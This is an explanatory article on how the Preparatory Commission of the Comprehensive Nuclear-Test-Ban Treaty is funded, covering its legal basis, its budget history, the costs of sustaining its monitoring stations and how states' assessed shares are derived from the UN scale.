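# How the Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty's Preparatory Commission Is Funded, and What That Implies for an AI Verification Body

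## What is the Preparatory Commission, and why do signatories owe it money?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is an international agreement to ban all nuclear explosions, whether for weapons or any other purpose. The United Nations General Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996, and it opened for signature two weeks later, but it is still not in force. In the meantime, the states that have signed it pay about $139 million a year to an interim body in Vienna, the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (the Commission). The Commission builds and runs a worldwide network for detecting nuclear tests. It publishes under the initials CTBTO, which strictly belong to the permanent organisation that will replace it once the treaty takes effect.

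### The treaty and its 44-state condition

A state that joins the treaty promises not to set off any nuclear explosion, whether or not it is a weapon test, and to stop anyone else from doing so in places it governs or controls. This is the core of Article I, which is reprinted in the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998). The ban applies underground, under water and in the air. It has no lower threshold, so even a very small nuclear explosion breaches it.

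The treaty is not yet in force because all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 must ratify it first. It becomes binding 180 days after the last of them does so, which means any one of them can hold it up for everyone else. To ratify, a state completes the approval process its constitution requires and deposits its ratification document with the UN Secretary-General. According to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025), the 44 are the states that took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum where the final negotiations took place, and that also had nuclear power or research reactors listed by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

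The treaty cannot enter into force until nine more states ratify it. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed it, but India, North Korea and Pakistan have not. Russia had ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification on 2 November 2023, according to *CTBTO Preparatory Commission*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing.

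Elsewhere support is close to universal. At the end of 2025 the treaty had 187 signatories and 178 ratifications. Tonga, which had not signed by then, became the 179th state to ratify on 7 July 2026, according to CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026). That should bring the number of signatories to 188.

### The Commission, its staff and its stations

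The treaty requires its verification system to be working on the day it enters into force, but the permanent organisation cannot exist until then. A global network of detectors takes years to build, so the signatories created the Commission on 19 November 1996 to build it in advance, and also to encourage states to sign and ratify the treaty.

The Commission has two main organs. A plenary of all signatories sets policy and adopts the budget, advised by one working group on money and administration and another on verification. The Provisional Technical Secretariat (the Secretariat) does the daily work, and had 325 staff on fixed-term contracts at the end of 2025, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The Commission has its own members and budget and is not part of the United Nations, though it follows UN practice on staff and finance and has had a formal relationship agreement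 with the UN since 2000.

Members pay mainly for the International Monitoring System (the monitoring system), a planned network of 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. Seismic stations detect shock waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound in the air. Radionuclide stations collect the radioactive particles and gases that would show that an explosion was nuclear. The International Data Centre in Vienna, a division of the Secretariat, processes the data and sends them to signatories.

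By the end of 2025 the Secretariat had certified 293 of the 321 stations. They are officially in "provisional operation", but they work. The network detected all six tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017, with 22 stations helping to locate the first and 189 the last. On-site inspection is the only part of the verification system that nobody can use yet, because a state can request an inspection only after the treaty enters into force. Signatories are therefore paying for a service they already receive as well as for preparations, which probably helps explain why the payments have lasted so long.

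### What the signatories agreed in 1996

Signatories owe the Preparatory Commission money under CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996), which they adopted in New York on 19 November 1996. Paragraph 4 makes every state that signs the treaty a member of the Commission. Under paragraph 5(a), the Commission's costs, including those of the Secretariat, "shall be met annually by all States Signatories". They divide these costs using the UN scale, the table of percentages by which UN members share the UN's regular budget, with two adjustments. One accounts for the slight difference between the treaty's signatories and the UN's membership. The other accounts for "timing of signature", so a state's liability depends on when it signed. The resolution contains no formula for either adjustment.

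Under paragraph 5(c), the Commission may spend the money on its running costs, on capital investment in the monitoring system and the data centre, and on operating and maintaining both until they are formally commissioned. The funding period runs from the treaty's opening for signature to the close of the first conference of states parties, which must meet within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force. Nobody in 1996 could know when that would be, and the signatories set neither a final date nor a ceiling on the sums. The text also has no paragraph on leaving the Commission. The Commission decides by consensus where possible, but if consensus fails, a two-thirds majority can decide matters of substance, so in principle a signatory can owe its share of a budget it opposed.

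A state therefore owes dues once it signs the treaty, and ratifying does not change what it owes. China and Egypt have never ratified, yet CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) lists both among the states that had paid their 2025 dues in full by 31 December. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023 but is still a signatory, so it remains a member and still owes its share of the costs. India, North Korea and Pakistan owe nothing because they never signed. A non-signatory that hosts or will host a station can attend some technical meetings as an observer, but it has no say in decisions.

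Once the treaty is in force, Article II, paragraph 9, puts the costs of the permanent organisation on the states party to it, again by an adjusted UN scale. Signing alone would no longer oblige a state to pay. The big holdouts would all be parties by then, since the treaty cannot take effect until they ratify it. Nepal, Somalia and Yemen have signed but not ratified, and are not among the 44 states whose ratification is required, so they would no longer have to contribute unless they had ratified in the meantime.

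### The first bill

The first attempt to put this into practice failed. The Commission met on 20 November 1996, the day after the resolution, with a draft budget of $3,944,500 to cover it to the end of March. Johnson (1996) reported in *First Preparatory Commission Meeting of the CTBTO*, an account for the disarmament group the Acronym Institute, that delegations negotiated the figure down to about $3.5 million. The main obstacle was that Russia would not accept a budget, even provisionally, until the others had agreed which countries would get the senior posts in the Secretariat. Iran vetoed the last compromise, and the session broke off on 22 November.

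Two delegations objected to the payments themselves. Bangladesh wanted the least developed countries exempted, and Brazil complained that everyone was paying for an "over elaborate" system just to make sure that a few nuclear-weapon states were not testing.

The session resumed in Geneva in March 1997 for five days. The Commission adopted the budget and the scale on 7 March, according to CTBTO's *Report of the First Session of the Preparatory Commission* (1997), and the Secretariat opened in Vienna ten days later. The budget decision, CTBTO's *Adoption du budget pour 1996 et 1997* (1997), lists the amounts. For 1996 the signatories owed a total of $173,600, nearly all of it for documents and interpreters, plus $2,100 in overtime for putting up the platforms at the signing ceremony. For 1997 they owed $27,754,727, of which $12.56 million was for verification, including $6 million to buy and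 install seismic stations.

The Commission divided this among the 142 states that had signed by then and asked each to pay in full within 30 days of receiving the request. The United States owed $7,037,203 for 1997, or 25.35% of the total. Brazil owed $456,011. States at the bottom of the scale owed $2,815 each, including Bangladesh, which had argued unsuccessfully for exemption.

### The promise to deduct

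Article II, paragraph 10, of the treaty provides that what a state has paid to the Commission "shall be deducted in an appropriate way" from its later contributions to the permanent organisation. The first budget decision used almost the same wording for the much smaller sums that some states had advanced for start-up costs, which the Commission was to subtract from their first bills. Such a deduction is simple enough when it covers only a few months of expenses.

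From 1997 through 2025, the Commission's budgets totalled $3,145.76 million, with the euro portion converted at the July 2025 rate. At that rate, the 2025 budget was worth about $149 million (the usual figure of $139 million counts one euro as one dollar). The accumulated claim therefore equals around 21 years of budgets at the current level, or slightly less excluding bills that states never paid. If every state took its full deduction at once, the new organisation would have almost no income from its founding members for two decades, just when it had to take on inspections as well.

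It could spread the deductions over many years, but then a second difficulty appears. Suppose the organisation needs an amount B in a given year and grants credits of C, divided among states in proportion to what each has paid in the past. To be left with B it has to bill B + C. A state with a share s of the new scale and a share p of all past payments then pays

s(B + C) − pC = sB + (s − p)C.

If the two shares are equal, the second term is zero and the credit is worth nothing. For example, with a budget of $150 million and credits of $30 million, a state that has always paid 10% gets a bill for $18 million, subtracts its $3 million credit, and pays $15 million, the same as it would have paid with no deduction. A newcomer with a 1% share and no past payments pays $1.8 million instead of $1.5 million.

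So the promise cannot repay the payers as a group. At most it can shift costs from states that paid faithfully onto those that stayed out, fell behind or now have a larger share than they used to. This gives some protection against free riding, and India or Pakistan might face an entry charge if they joined. Even this is uncertain, because "in an appropriate way" fixes no rate or period, the founding conference would have to agree on a method, and the clause has no effect until the treaty is in force. Paragraph 20 of the 1996 resolution offers a more solid return. It passes the Commission's assets to the permanent organisation, so members would at least start with a network they had already paid for.

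### Is payment a legal duty?

A signatory's assessed contribution is the share of the budget it owes each year. A voluntary contribution is anything given beyond that, in money, equipment or staff, and it may come from states, international organisations or other donors (CTBTO, *The Preparatory Commission*). Thirteen states made voluntary contributions in 2025, and the European Union funded several activities with a large grant. Voluntary contributions come "on top of regular payments" (CTBTO, *Voluntary Contributions*, 2025), so a state that makes one still owes its assessed contribution.

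Governments and their advisers disagree about how binding the duty to pay is. Global Affairs Canada's entry in the federal spending records, *Canada's assessed contribution to CTBTO Vienna International Centre*, describes the country's January 2026 assessed contribution of C$7,798,998.62 as "a legally binding obligation of membership and a non-discretionary expenditure". Canada has ratified the treaty, but its implementing statute still carries the text in a schedule marked as not in force. The obligation Canada recognises must come from belonging to the Commission, since the treaty does not yet bind anyone.

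Some in Washington disagree. In *America Needs to Rethink Its Commitments to the CTBTO*, published by the conservative think tank the Hudson Institute, DiNanno argues that the United States has no international legal obligations under a treaty it never ratified, particularly after George W. Bush's administration publicly disowned any such obligations. He describes American support as "voluntary" and in-kind contributions.

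He has a case about the treaty itself, but the demand for money rests on the resolution, and his argument does not apply to that. He could argue more strongly that the resolution is not a treaty either. Diplomats adopted it at a meeting, no parliament had to approve it, and it is open to question whether such a text can oblige a state to pay for decades. But its wording is mandatory throughout and refers to each signatory's "financial obligations". The signatories adopted it by consensus, and the United States took part in the session that approved the first budget and scale. A state that joins a body on terms it helped to settle, and keeps its seat there, cannot easily claim that its dues are voluntary. Canada's reading seems better, although a single government's accounts are evidence only of how that government sees the matter.

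The resolution provides no court to decide the point, and its only penalty for non-payment is the loss of a vote after a year. Whether a signatory pays therefore depends largely on how its own government treats the bill. Canada's foreign ministry considers the payment non-discretionary, while members of the US Congress have insisted on limiting what American money may pay for.

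## What does the Commission cost, and what does the money buy?

The Commission's budget was $81,495,700 plus €57,813,100 for 2025, and is $80,615,700 plus €58,693,100 for 2026. The Commission adds the two parts at a fixed budget rate of one euro to one dollar, which gives a total of $139,308,800 in both years. The 2026 budget moved 880,000 from the dollar part to the euro part.

Nobody can buy euros at that price. At the rate the CTBTO used in July 2025, a euro cost about $1.17, so the 2025 budget was worth about $149 million. The 2026 budget is worth slightly more at that rate because of the 880,000 that moved into euros.

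The Commission uses two currencies to limit the harm from changes in the exchange rate between the dollar and the euro. In 1997 the whole budget was in dollars, although the Secretariat was in Vienna and had to pay many of its costs in Austrian schillings. The draft budget decision, CTBTO's *Adoption of the Provisional Budget for 1996 and 1997* (1997), used a rate of 10.8 schillings to the dollar. If the dollar had fallen below that rate, the same budget would have bought less.

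Signatories now pay part of their dues in dollars and part in euros. If they had instead paid the €57.8 million euro part of the 2025 budget as $57.8 million, the Secretariat could have exchanged that for only €49.5 million at the July 2025 rate, €8.3 million too little. Under the present system it receives the euros it needs, and governments that collect taxes in other currencies carry the exchange-rate risk.

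### Programmes, people and funds

The Commission's Executive Secretary told signatories that about 80% of the 2025 budget was for verification (Floyd, 2024, *Opening Statement of the Executive Secretary*). *Navigating the CTBTO*, a guide for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (Mayhew and Höfter, 2024), lists the budget's seven programmes. Three are technical and cover the monitoring system, the data centre and on-site inspection. The other four cover evaluation and audit, support for meetings, administration, and legal and external relations.

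The $79.94 million budget that the Commission adopted for 2000 gives an idea of how the verification money is divided (CTBTO 1999). The monitoring system got $40.22 million, the data centre $12.63 million, the communications network that links them $7.34 million, on-site inspection $2.88 million and evaluation $0.89 million. These five verification items also come to 80% of the budget, so verification's share is almost the same now as it was 25 years ago.

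Verification takes a smaller share of the staff than of the money. Of the 325 staff at the end of 2025, 103 worked in the data centre, 78 on the monitoring system, 33 on inspections and 4 on quality management. The remaining 107, a third of the staff, worked in administration (45), legal and external relations (37), human resources (12), the Executive Secretary's office (9) and internal audit (4). Verification's share of the staff is probably smaller because so much of the work happens outside Vienna. Local operators run the stations, and specialised manufacturers supply and service much of the equipment. At the end of 2025 the Secretariat had contracts or similar arrangements for 151 stations, and over the year it committed $96 million to purchases of all kinds.

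Replacing a station or laying a submarine cable can take longer than a budget period, so the Commission keeps some money in separate funds. The Capital Investment Fund pays for installing and upgrading stations. It accounts for $557.57 million, or about 18%, of the total budgeted from 1997 through 2025. Under CTBTO's *Financial Regulations and Rules* (2022), one part of the fund is for installation and another is for sustainment, which means operating, repairing and replacing stations after they are built.

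Multiyear funds pay for other projects that run across budget periods. Some of the Commission's costs are very uneven. For example, Scoop (2011) reported that in October 2011 the Commission approved $10.3 million for a single inspection exercise in 2014. It planned the next exercise for 2026 in Namibia.

These funds help explain why the Secretariat spent $157,957,387 in 2025, well above the budget of $139.3 million. Of this, $122.5 million came from the General Fund, which covers ordinary running costs, $23.5 million from the Capital Investment Fund and $11.9 million from the multiyear funds. Some of that money came from earlier budgets, and the exchange rate probably explains a good part of the rest of the gap, because the budget figure values each euro at only one dollar. The General Fund finished the year with $5.3 million, or 4.13%, unused.

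### The budget since 1997

The budget grew quickly at first, from $27.8 million in 1997 to $74.7 million in 1999, and then more slowly, to the $83.5 million that CTBTO (2000) gives for 2001. For a while the Secretariat could not spend all it had. According to *Annex G Expenditure by Other Verification Agencies*, from the Australian foreign ministry (DFAT), it spent only $32.8 million in 1998 because station projects were running late, and in 2000 it was still about $6 million under budget.

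By 2007 the Commission had adopted the two-currency system. The budget that year was $48,277,100 plus €48,564,400, according to Scoop's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission concludes session* (2006). CTBTO put the total at $110 million, which implies an exchange rate of about $1.27 to the euro.

The table adjusts these figures for inflation using the US consumer price index. By 2025, US prices had roughly doubled since 1997 and risen by about 87% since 2000 and 55% since 2007.

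| Year | Budget | Value in dollars | Value in 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $27.8m | $27.8m | $56m |
| 2000 | $79.9m | $79.9m | $149m |
| 2001 | $83.5m | $83.5m | $152m |
| 2007 | $48.3m + €48.6m | $110m | $171m |
| 2025 | $81.5m + €57.8m | $149m | $149m |
| 2026 | $80.6m + €58.7m | $149m | $145m, if prices rise 3% |

In real terms, the 2025 budget was about the same as the 2000 budget and 13% below the 2007 budget. The comparison is rough, because a large part of the spending is in euros and the price of a cable ship does not follow consumer prices. If one euro counts as one dollar in both years, the fall since 2007 is about 7%. Either way, the budget has not kept up with prices since 2007, while the number of stations to look after has grown.

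The network costs less to run than the experts who planned it expected. CTBTO's *Report of Working Group B to the Second Session* (1997) gives a first estimate of $130-140 million in remaining investment, followed by annual costs of $50 million for operations and $30-40 million for verification staff. Those annual costs total $80-90 million, or about $160-180 million in 2025 prices, compared with about $119 million for verification in the 2025 budget.

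Building the network, however, cost far more than they expected. The $557.57 million for the Capital Investment Fund is about four times their estimate, although it includes upgrades and replacements and is not adjusted for inflation. The low running costs may mean that the Secretariat is efficient, or that it has been putting off work. Its own account of the stations suggests that it has put off at least some work.

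### Why a nearly finished network costs as much

In 2000, half the budget went on establishing and upgrading stations. Most of the stations are now certified, but their equipment wears out and has to be replaced, which keeps costs up. If a station's equipment lasts 20 years, a network of 300 stations needs an average of 15 complete replacements a year. The actual figure depends on the type of station, and the work comes in waves because the Secretariat built many stations at around the same time.

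Some of the equipment is older than the network because the Commission began by taking over existing national stations. This helped it start quickly, but Mayhew and Höfter report that the equipment at some older sites is becoming obsolete. According to CTBTO's *Hydroacoustic Supplier Event 2026* (2026), the oldest station with hydrophones (underwater microphones) is 26 years old, and the median age is 20.

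In 2025 more than 130 stations needed maintenance or technical support. The Secretariat made 18 urgent purchases for stations that were out of action or at risk of it. It also worked on 62 projects to replace or renovate worn-out equipment, and finished 13. Its policy is to start with components that fail often or would put a station out of action for a long time, and to keep sturdier ones running past their planned lifetimes. This saves money and has worked so far, but CTBTO warns that the Secretariat cannot keep running equipment past its useful life. Each postponed replacement also adds to the work a later budget must cover.

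The Commission pays for only part of the monitoring system. Countries that host the 120 planned auxiliary seismic stations, which supplement the primary seismic network, must pay to operate and maintain them. The Commission's regular budget covers only the cost of authenticating the stations' data and sending it to Vienna. Many developing countries struggle to pay these costs. In 2024 the auxiliary stations delivered 84.14% of their data, compared with 87.82% for the primary seismic stations and 97.54% for the infrasound stations. The Secretariat has made a preliminary estimate of what the auxiliary network needs, and signatories are discussing how to treat these stations.

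Single repairs can also be very expensive. *Lifecycle of IMS hydroacoustic hydrophone stations, and technical approach to their sustainment* describes the six hydrophone stations as the most expensive in the network and the hardest to sustain. Their sensors float at least 500 metres above the seabed and are connected to shore by long fibre-optic cables. At one station the cable goes down to about 5,200 metres. The United States pledged up to $25.5 million to rebuild station HA4, in the French Southern Territories, according to CTBTO's *Large voluntary contribution by the United States*. That is more than the Capital Investment Fund spent on the whole network in 2025.

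A repair at station HA8, off Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean, had to wait 12 years. In March 2014 the cable to the station's northern group of hydrophones broke 189 kilometres from shore, at a depth of more than 1.5 kilometres. The southern group kept working, but the northern one sent no data until a cable ship repaired the break in 2026. CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired* describes the work. The crew lifted the end leading to the hydrophones on board, tested it and found that they still worked. The crew then recovered the shoreward end and spliced new cable into the gap, and data reached Vienna again on 17 June. The United States, the United Kingdom and four other countries helped provide the resources.

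CTBTO sees the repair as a reason to sustain old stations instead of replacing them, provided the resources are available when needed. That is fair, since a full rebuild would have cost more. But the hydrophones might easily have failed during their 12 years in deep water, and the network had weaker coverage of the northern and western Indian Ocean throughout. Engineers at the Secretariat are working on a modular design, not yet ready for use, that would let them repair underwater parts in place.

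### Zero nominal growth

The Commission approves a programme and budget every two years and adjusts the second year's figures before that year begins. According to Mayhew and Höfter, it traditionally follows zero real growth, so the budget rises only with inflation. The 2025 budget was about $5.5 million, or 4%, higher than the 2024 budget, and the Secretariat expected to use $4.5 million of miscellaneous income to reduce what signatories had to pay.

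In November 2024 Floyd told the Commission that staying at the current level of funding "won't work" and would put the network at high risk. He asked signatories to "rebase the budget", meaning raise it to a higher level and continue from there, starting with 2026-2027. The Secretariat had worked out the age and expected life of the equipment and costed several options, as part of a plan that runs to 2048. Floyd also warned against letting the budget fall behind inflation.

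In late 2025 the Commission adopted zero nominal growth for 2026-2027, which keeps the budget at the same figure even if prices rise.

The main argument for the freeze is that governments are short of money, and Floyd attributed the decision to "the fiscal challenges of our times". Some signatories also argue on principle that the Commission should not fully maintain the network until the treaty enters into force, because the network is only provisional before then. Others answer that neglect now will mean much higher costs later, and that the stations are already producing valuable data.

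The objection has some force, because if the treaty is decades from taking effect, equipment the Commission buys today will wear out before anyone has a legal right to rely on it. But the verification system has to be ready whenever the treaty takes effect, so the Commission cannot safely let the network run down and plan to restore it just in time.

The cost of the freeze depends on inflation. If the Commission's costs rise by 3% a year, it would need $143.5 million in 2026 and $147.8 million in 2027 to buy what it bought with $139.3 million in 2025. It would be short by $4.2 million in 2026 and $8.5 million in 2027, or $12.7 million in total. The two-year shortfall would be $8.4 million with 2% inflation and $16.9 million with 4%.

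The cuts are unlikely to fall evenly, because the Secretariat can postpone replacing a seismometer more easily than it can reduce salaries in the middle of a contract. The Advisory Group, a panel of financial experts who are nominated by signatories but serve in a personal capacity, is worried about the effect on the Commission's programmes, particularly sustainment. The EU shared this concern in its *EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-ninth session* (May 2026) and pointed to the network's growing "technical debt", or backlog of postponed work. It also backed the Advisory Group's recommendation that the Secretariat prepare options for adjusting its 2026-2029 strategy. But the EU did not ask the Commission to reverse the freeze, and it supported the Secretariat's proposed budget update for 2027.

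Signatories did provide some extra money by giving up their claim to $12.4 million, or 47%, of the $26.1 million cash surplus from the 2022-2023 budget period. Of the $12.4 million, $9.9 million went to sustaining the monitoring system, $2.3 million to training and other help for signatories that want to use the data, and about $0.1 million to other activities.

At 3% inflation, that is almost as much as the freeze would cost over two years, so the Commission would have roughly covered the loss for 2026-2027, but not paid for the increase Floyd wanted. The surplus is also a one-time sum. Even if the Commission returns to zero real growth in 2028, its budget will buy about 6% less than it did in 2025, and it would need another $8.5 million a year to make up the difference. It may not have another surplus to draw on, because signatories left a larger share of their dues unpaid at the end of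 2025 than a year earlier.

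## How is each state's share calculated?

The Commission bases each state's share on the UN scale, which reflects what members can afford. It raises each rate slightly so that the rates add up to 100% without the states that never signed the treaty. Under this method, the United States owes 22.6% of the 2026 bill, China 20.5% and Japan 7.1%, about half of the total between them.

### How the UN sets its scale

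UN members are meant to pay "broadly according to capacity to pay", and the General Assembly revises the UN scale every three years. Its *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) sets the current rates, which run from 0.001% to 22% and apply from 2025 to 2027. The UN Committee on Contributions, a panel of 18 experts, prepares the figures and describes the calculation in its *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2024).

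The calculation starts with gross national income, the total income of a country's residents. The UN's statisticians convert each state's income into dollars, usually at market exchange rates, average it over several years and express it as a share of all members' total income. The American share of that total was 24.976%.

They then allow for foreign debt. For each state below the World Bank's high-income threshold, they subtract 12.5% of its external debt from its yearly income, as if it were repaying the debt over eight years. They then recalculate all the shares using the reduced incomes, which moves only about 0.77 percentage points of the scale in total.

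The allowance for low income per head moves about ten times as much. If a state's income per head is y and the average for all members is T, and y is below T, its share falls by

0.8 × (1 − y/T).

Bangladesh, for example, had an income of about $2,546 per head, compared with an average of $11,685. The formula cuts its share by about 63%, from 0.455% to 0.169%. States above the average make up the difference in proportion to their incomes, though the United States is exempt because of a ceiling applied later in the calculation.

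The last steps apply three limits. No state pays less than 0.001%, no state on the UN's list of least developed countries pays more than 0.01%, and no state pays more than 22%. Other states' shares rise or fall to offset the effect of these limits. The statisticians do the whole calculation twice, once with income data for 2020-2022 and once with data for 2017-2022, and average the two results.

The table follows six states through these steps. All figures are percentages.

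| State | Share of world income | After debt | After low income | After floor | After poorest-country cap | After 22% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24.976 | 25.283 | 25.283 | 25.283 | 25.283 | 22.000 |
| China | 18.448 | 18.354 | 19.319 | 19.316 | 19.374 | 20.004 |
| Japan | 5.500 | 5.568 | 6.595 | 6.594 | 6.614 | 6.930 |
| Poland | 0.660 | 0.668 | 0.791 | 0.790 | 0.793 | 0.831 |
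| Bangladesh | 0.460 | 0.455 | 0.169 | 0.168 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Burundi | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Only the United States benefits from the 22% ceiling, which shifts about 3.3 percentage points onto other members. Japan and Poland pay about 26% more than their shares of world income, while the United States pays 12% less. The cap for the poorest countries holds down Bangladesh's rate, which would be about 17 times as high if Bangladesh lost its place on the list of those countries.

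### From the UN scale to the Commission's

The Commission adopts a scale of its own, as it did for 2000 in the CTBTO Preparatory Commission's *Annex 10 to the report of the 10th session* (1999). The 1996 resolution gives no formula for adjusting the UN scale to the Commission's membership, but the simplest method is to divide each signatory's UN rate by the sum of all signatories' UN rates. If u is a state's UN rate and U is that sum, the state owes

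(u / U) × the budget,

once for the dollar part and once for the euro part.

At the start of 2026, nine UN members had not signed the treaty. Saudi Arabia has the highest UN rate of the nine, at 1.217%, followed by India at 1.106% and Pakistan at 0.123%. Bhutan, Mauritius, North Korea, South Sudan, Syria and Tonga together add 0.028%. Three signatories, the Cook Islands, the Holy See and Niue, are not UN members. If each counts at the minimum rate, U is 97.529%, and every signatory pays about 2.5% more than it would at its UN rate. India would owe roughly $904,000 plus €658,000 a year if it signed.

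The resolution also adjusts for when a state signs, which matters only if the state joins partway through a year. Tonga did so in 2026, but even a full year's dues at the minimum rate are less than $1,600.

Dividing by U pushes the American share above the 22% ceiling. The Commission could either accept that or cap the share again and divide the excess among the other states.

The amounts in the first budget decision (CTBTO Preparatory Commission, 1997) show that the Commission raised every state's UN rate in the same proportion and did not apply the UN ceiling, then 25%, a second time. A quarter of the 1997 budget of $27,754,727 would have been $6,938,682, but the United States owed $7,037,203, or 1.42% more. A state at the UN's minimum rate, then 0.01%, would have owed $2,775 but actually owed $2,815, which is also 1.42% more. Dividing Brazil's share of the budget by the same factor gives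 a UN rate of 1.62% almost exactly.

There is no obvious reason for the method to have changed since 1997, but the figures from that year can't show whether it has. Capping the US share at 22% would save the United States about $449,000 plus €327,000 in 2026.

One recent figure does not match the formula. Global Affairs Canada recorded an assessed contribution of C$7.8 million in January 2026, but the formula gives about C$5.4 million. The higher figure would be almost 4% of the budget. A different treatment of the ceiling could not explain the gap, because it would change Canada's share by less than 0.1 percentage points. The entry may cover more than one year's dues or include something besides dues, but it has no breakdown.

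### The bills for 2026

The table applies the formula to both parts of the 2026 budget. The last column converts the euros to dollars at $1.17 per euro. The amounts are before any credits, such as a state's share of an old cash surplus.

| State | Commission share | Dollar part | Euro part | Total in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.557% | $18.18m | €13.24m | $33.7m |
| China | 20.511% | $16.53m | €12.04m | $30.6m |
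| Japan | 7.106% | $5.73m | €4.17m | $10.6m |
| Poland | 0.852% | $686,900 | €500,100 | $1.27m |
| Bangladesh | 0.010% | $8,266 | €6,018 | $15,300 |
| Burundi | 0.001% | $827 | €602 | $1,530 |

In 1998 the General Assembly cut the minimum UN rate to a tenth of its former level, so states at the bottom of the scale now owe less than they did in 1997, even though the budget is more than five times as large. Bangladesh, by contrast, owes about five times what it did in 1997, because its economy has grown and its rate is now at the cap for the poorest countries.

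The American share has fallen since then, from 25.35% to 22.56%, because the General Assembly lowered the ceiling in 2001.

### China's rise

In 1997 China's UN rate was 0.74%, less than half of Brazil's. Under the Commission's method, China owed about $208,000 that year. It now owes nearly 150 times as much, because its share has grown 27-fold and the budget has grown fivefold.

| UN scale | United States | Japan | China |
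|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 25.000% | 15.650% | 0.740% |
| 2004-2006 | 22.000% | 19.468% | 2.053% |
| 2010-2012 | 22.000% | 12.530% | 3.189% |
| 2016-2018 | 22.000% | 9.680% | 7.921% |
| 2019-2021 | 22.000% | 8.564% | 12.005% |
| 2022-2024 | 22.000% | 8.033% | 15.254% |
| 2025-2027 | 22.000% | 6.930% | 20.004% |

The latest scale adopted by the General Assembly raised China's UN rate above 20% for the first time (The Japan Times, 2024). Economic growth explains only part of the increase. Between the last two scales, China's share of world income rose by 11%, but its UN rate rose by 31%.

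The rest comes from the allowance for low income per head. A state just below the average gets a small reduction, while a state just above it gets none and must help pay for other states' reductions. China's income per head was $11,683, within two dollars of the average. It was above the average in the three-year calculation but below it in the six-year one, so China's rate reflects only about half the effect so far. The rate will probably rise again in 2028, even if China's share of world income stays the same, and could come close to the 22% ceiling.

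Russia crossed the same line. Its share of world income fell very slightly between the two scales, but its rate rose 12%, from 1.866% to 2.094%. Members of the UN committee have discussed for years how to smooth this jump but have not agreed on a method.

China's rise has mostly replaced one large contributor to the Commission with another. Japan paid almost a fifth of the UN budget in the mid-2000s, and China pays about a fifth now. Unlike Japan, China has not ratified the treaty.

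### Nearly half from states that have not ratified

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* counts nine states, now including Russia, that have signed the treaty but not ratified it. Their shares of the Commission's budget are:

| State | Commission share |
|---|---|
| United States | 22.56% |
| China | 20.51% |
| Russia | 2.15% |
| Israel | 0.62% |
| Iran | 0.40% |
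| Egypt | 0.19% |
| Nepal, Somalia and Yemen together | 0.02% |
| **Total** | **46.44%** |

In money, this is about $37.4 million plus €27.3 million a year. Even without Russia, the total would be 44.3%.

The 1996 decision to charge states once they sign, rather than once they ratify, greatly lowered what each ratifying state pays. If only the states that have ratified had to pay, each would owe 87% more for the same budget, and Japan's share would rise from 7.1% to 13.3%. The network probably would not have reached its present size on those terms.

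The drawback is that the Commission relies on funding from governments that have not ratified the treaty it is preparing for. In the United States, Congress also has to approve the money each year. China has no such yearly public debate over the money, but no ratified treaty commits it to the work either.

### How well does the scale suit the Commission?

The great advantage of using the UN scale is that the signatories can leave disputes over it to the UN instead of negotiating their own. Dividing costs among 187 governments invites arguments. In June 2024, one member of the UN's expert Committee on Contributions wanted to reassign the economic and population data for Mayotte, Northern Cyprus, the Golan Heights and other disputed territories, and to use Russia's latest census. Another objected that the census included Crimea. The first member asked for a vote, but many of the others refused,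 and too few members were present to hold one.

The Commission can also update states' shares regularly without renegotiating how they are calculated. China's share could grow from under 1% to a fifth of the budget because China had already accepted the method that produced the increase. If the shares had been fixed in 1996, Japan would now be paying more than twice its current share, and someone would have had to persuade China to take over the difference.

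However, the scale measures ability to pay only roughly and with a delay. The rates for 2027 are based on incomes from 2017 to 2022. Ukraine's rate rose by 32% in the latest revision because rising prices increased its income in dollars, even though its real output shrank by an average of 4.2% a year over that period. Ukraine still paid its 2026 dues in full by August. Annual updates would reduce the delay, but many of the UN's experts oppose them because they would make governments' bills harder to predict.

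The shares also do not depend on who benefits from the monitoring. Japan and South Korea are among the states with the most reason to watch for North Korean tests, and together they pay 9.5%, but they would pay the same if they were in South America. This seems reasonable, because nobody has a good way to put a price on knowing that a distant state has not tested a weapon, and any government could argue that it cared less than its neighbours.

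The treatment of host states is harder to defend. Palau hosts an infrasound station but owes the same as states at the minimum rate that host nothing. Hosts are also expected to exempt the Commission from taxes and customs duties, and those with auxiliary seismic stations must pay to run them. According to CTBTO, only 50 of the 89 host states had signed an agreement or arrangement covering such matters by the end of 2025.

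Under Article IV, paragraph 22 of the treaty, a host state that pays certain station costs itself can have its yearly contribution reduced by up to half, and can spread the reduction over several years. Signatories asked for similar reductions before the treaty had taken effect, and the Secretariat listed their requests in the CTBTO Preparatory Commission's 25-page *1999 reduced assessments claims received from States Signatories* (1998). But these reductions only repay hosts for money spent on stations, rather than rewarding them for hosting. They are also worth almost nothing to Palau, whose whole bill is about $1,530.

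Very unequal bills may also affect how carefully members watch the budget. The Heritage Foundation (2019), a conservative American think tank, argued that such bills have given many UN members less incentive to take budgetary restraint seriously. The Commission's bills are just as unequal. At the start of 2026, its 125 smallest payers made up two-thirds of the signatories, enough to adopt a budget if consensus failed, but together they owe less than 1.7% of the total.

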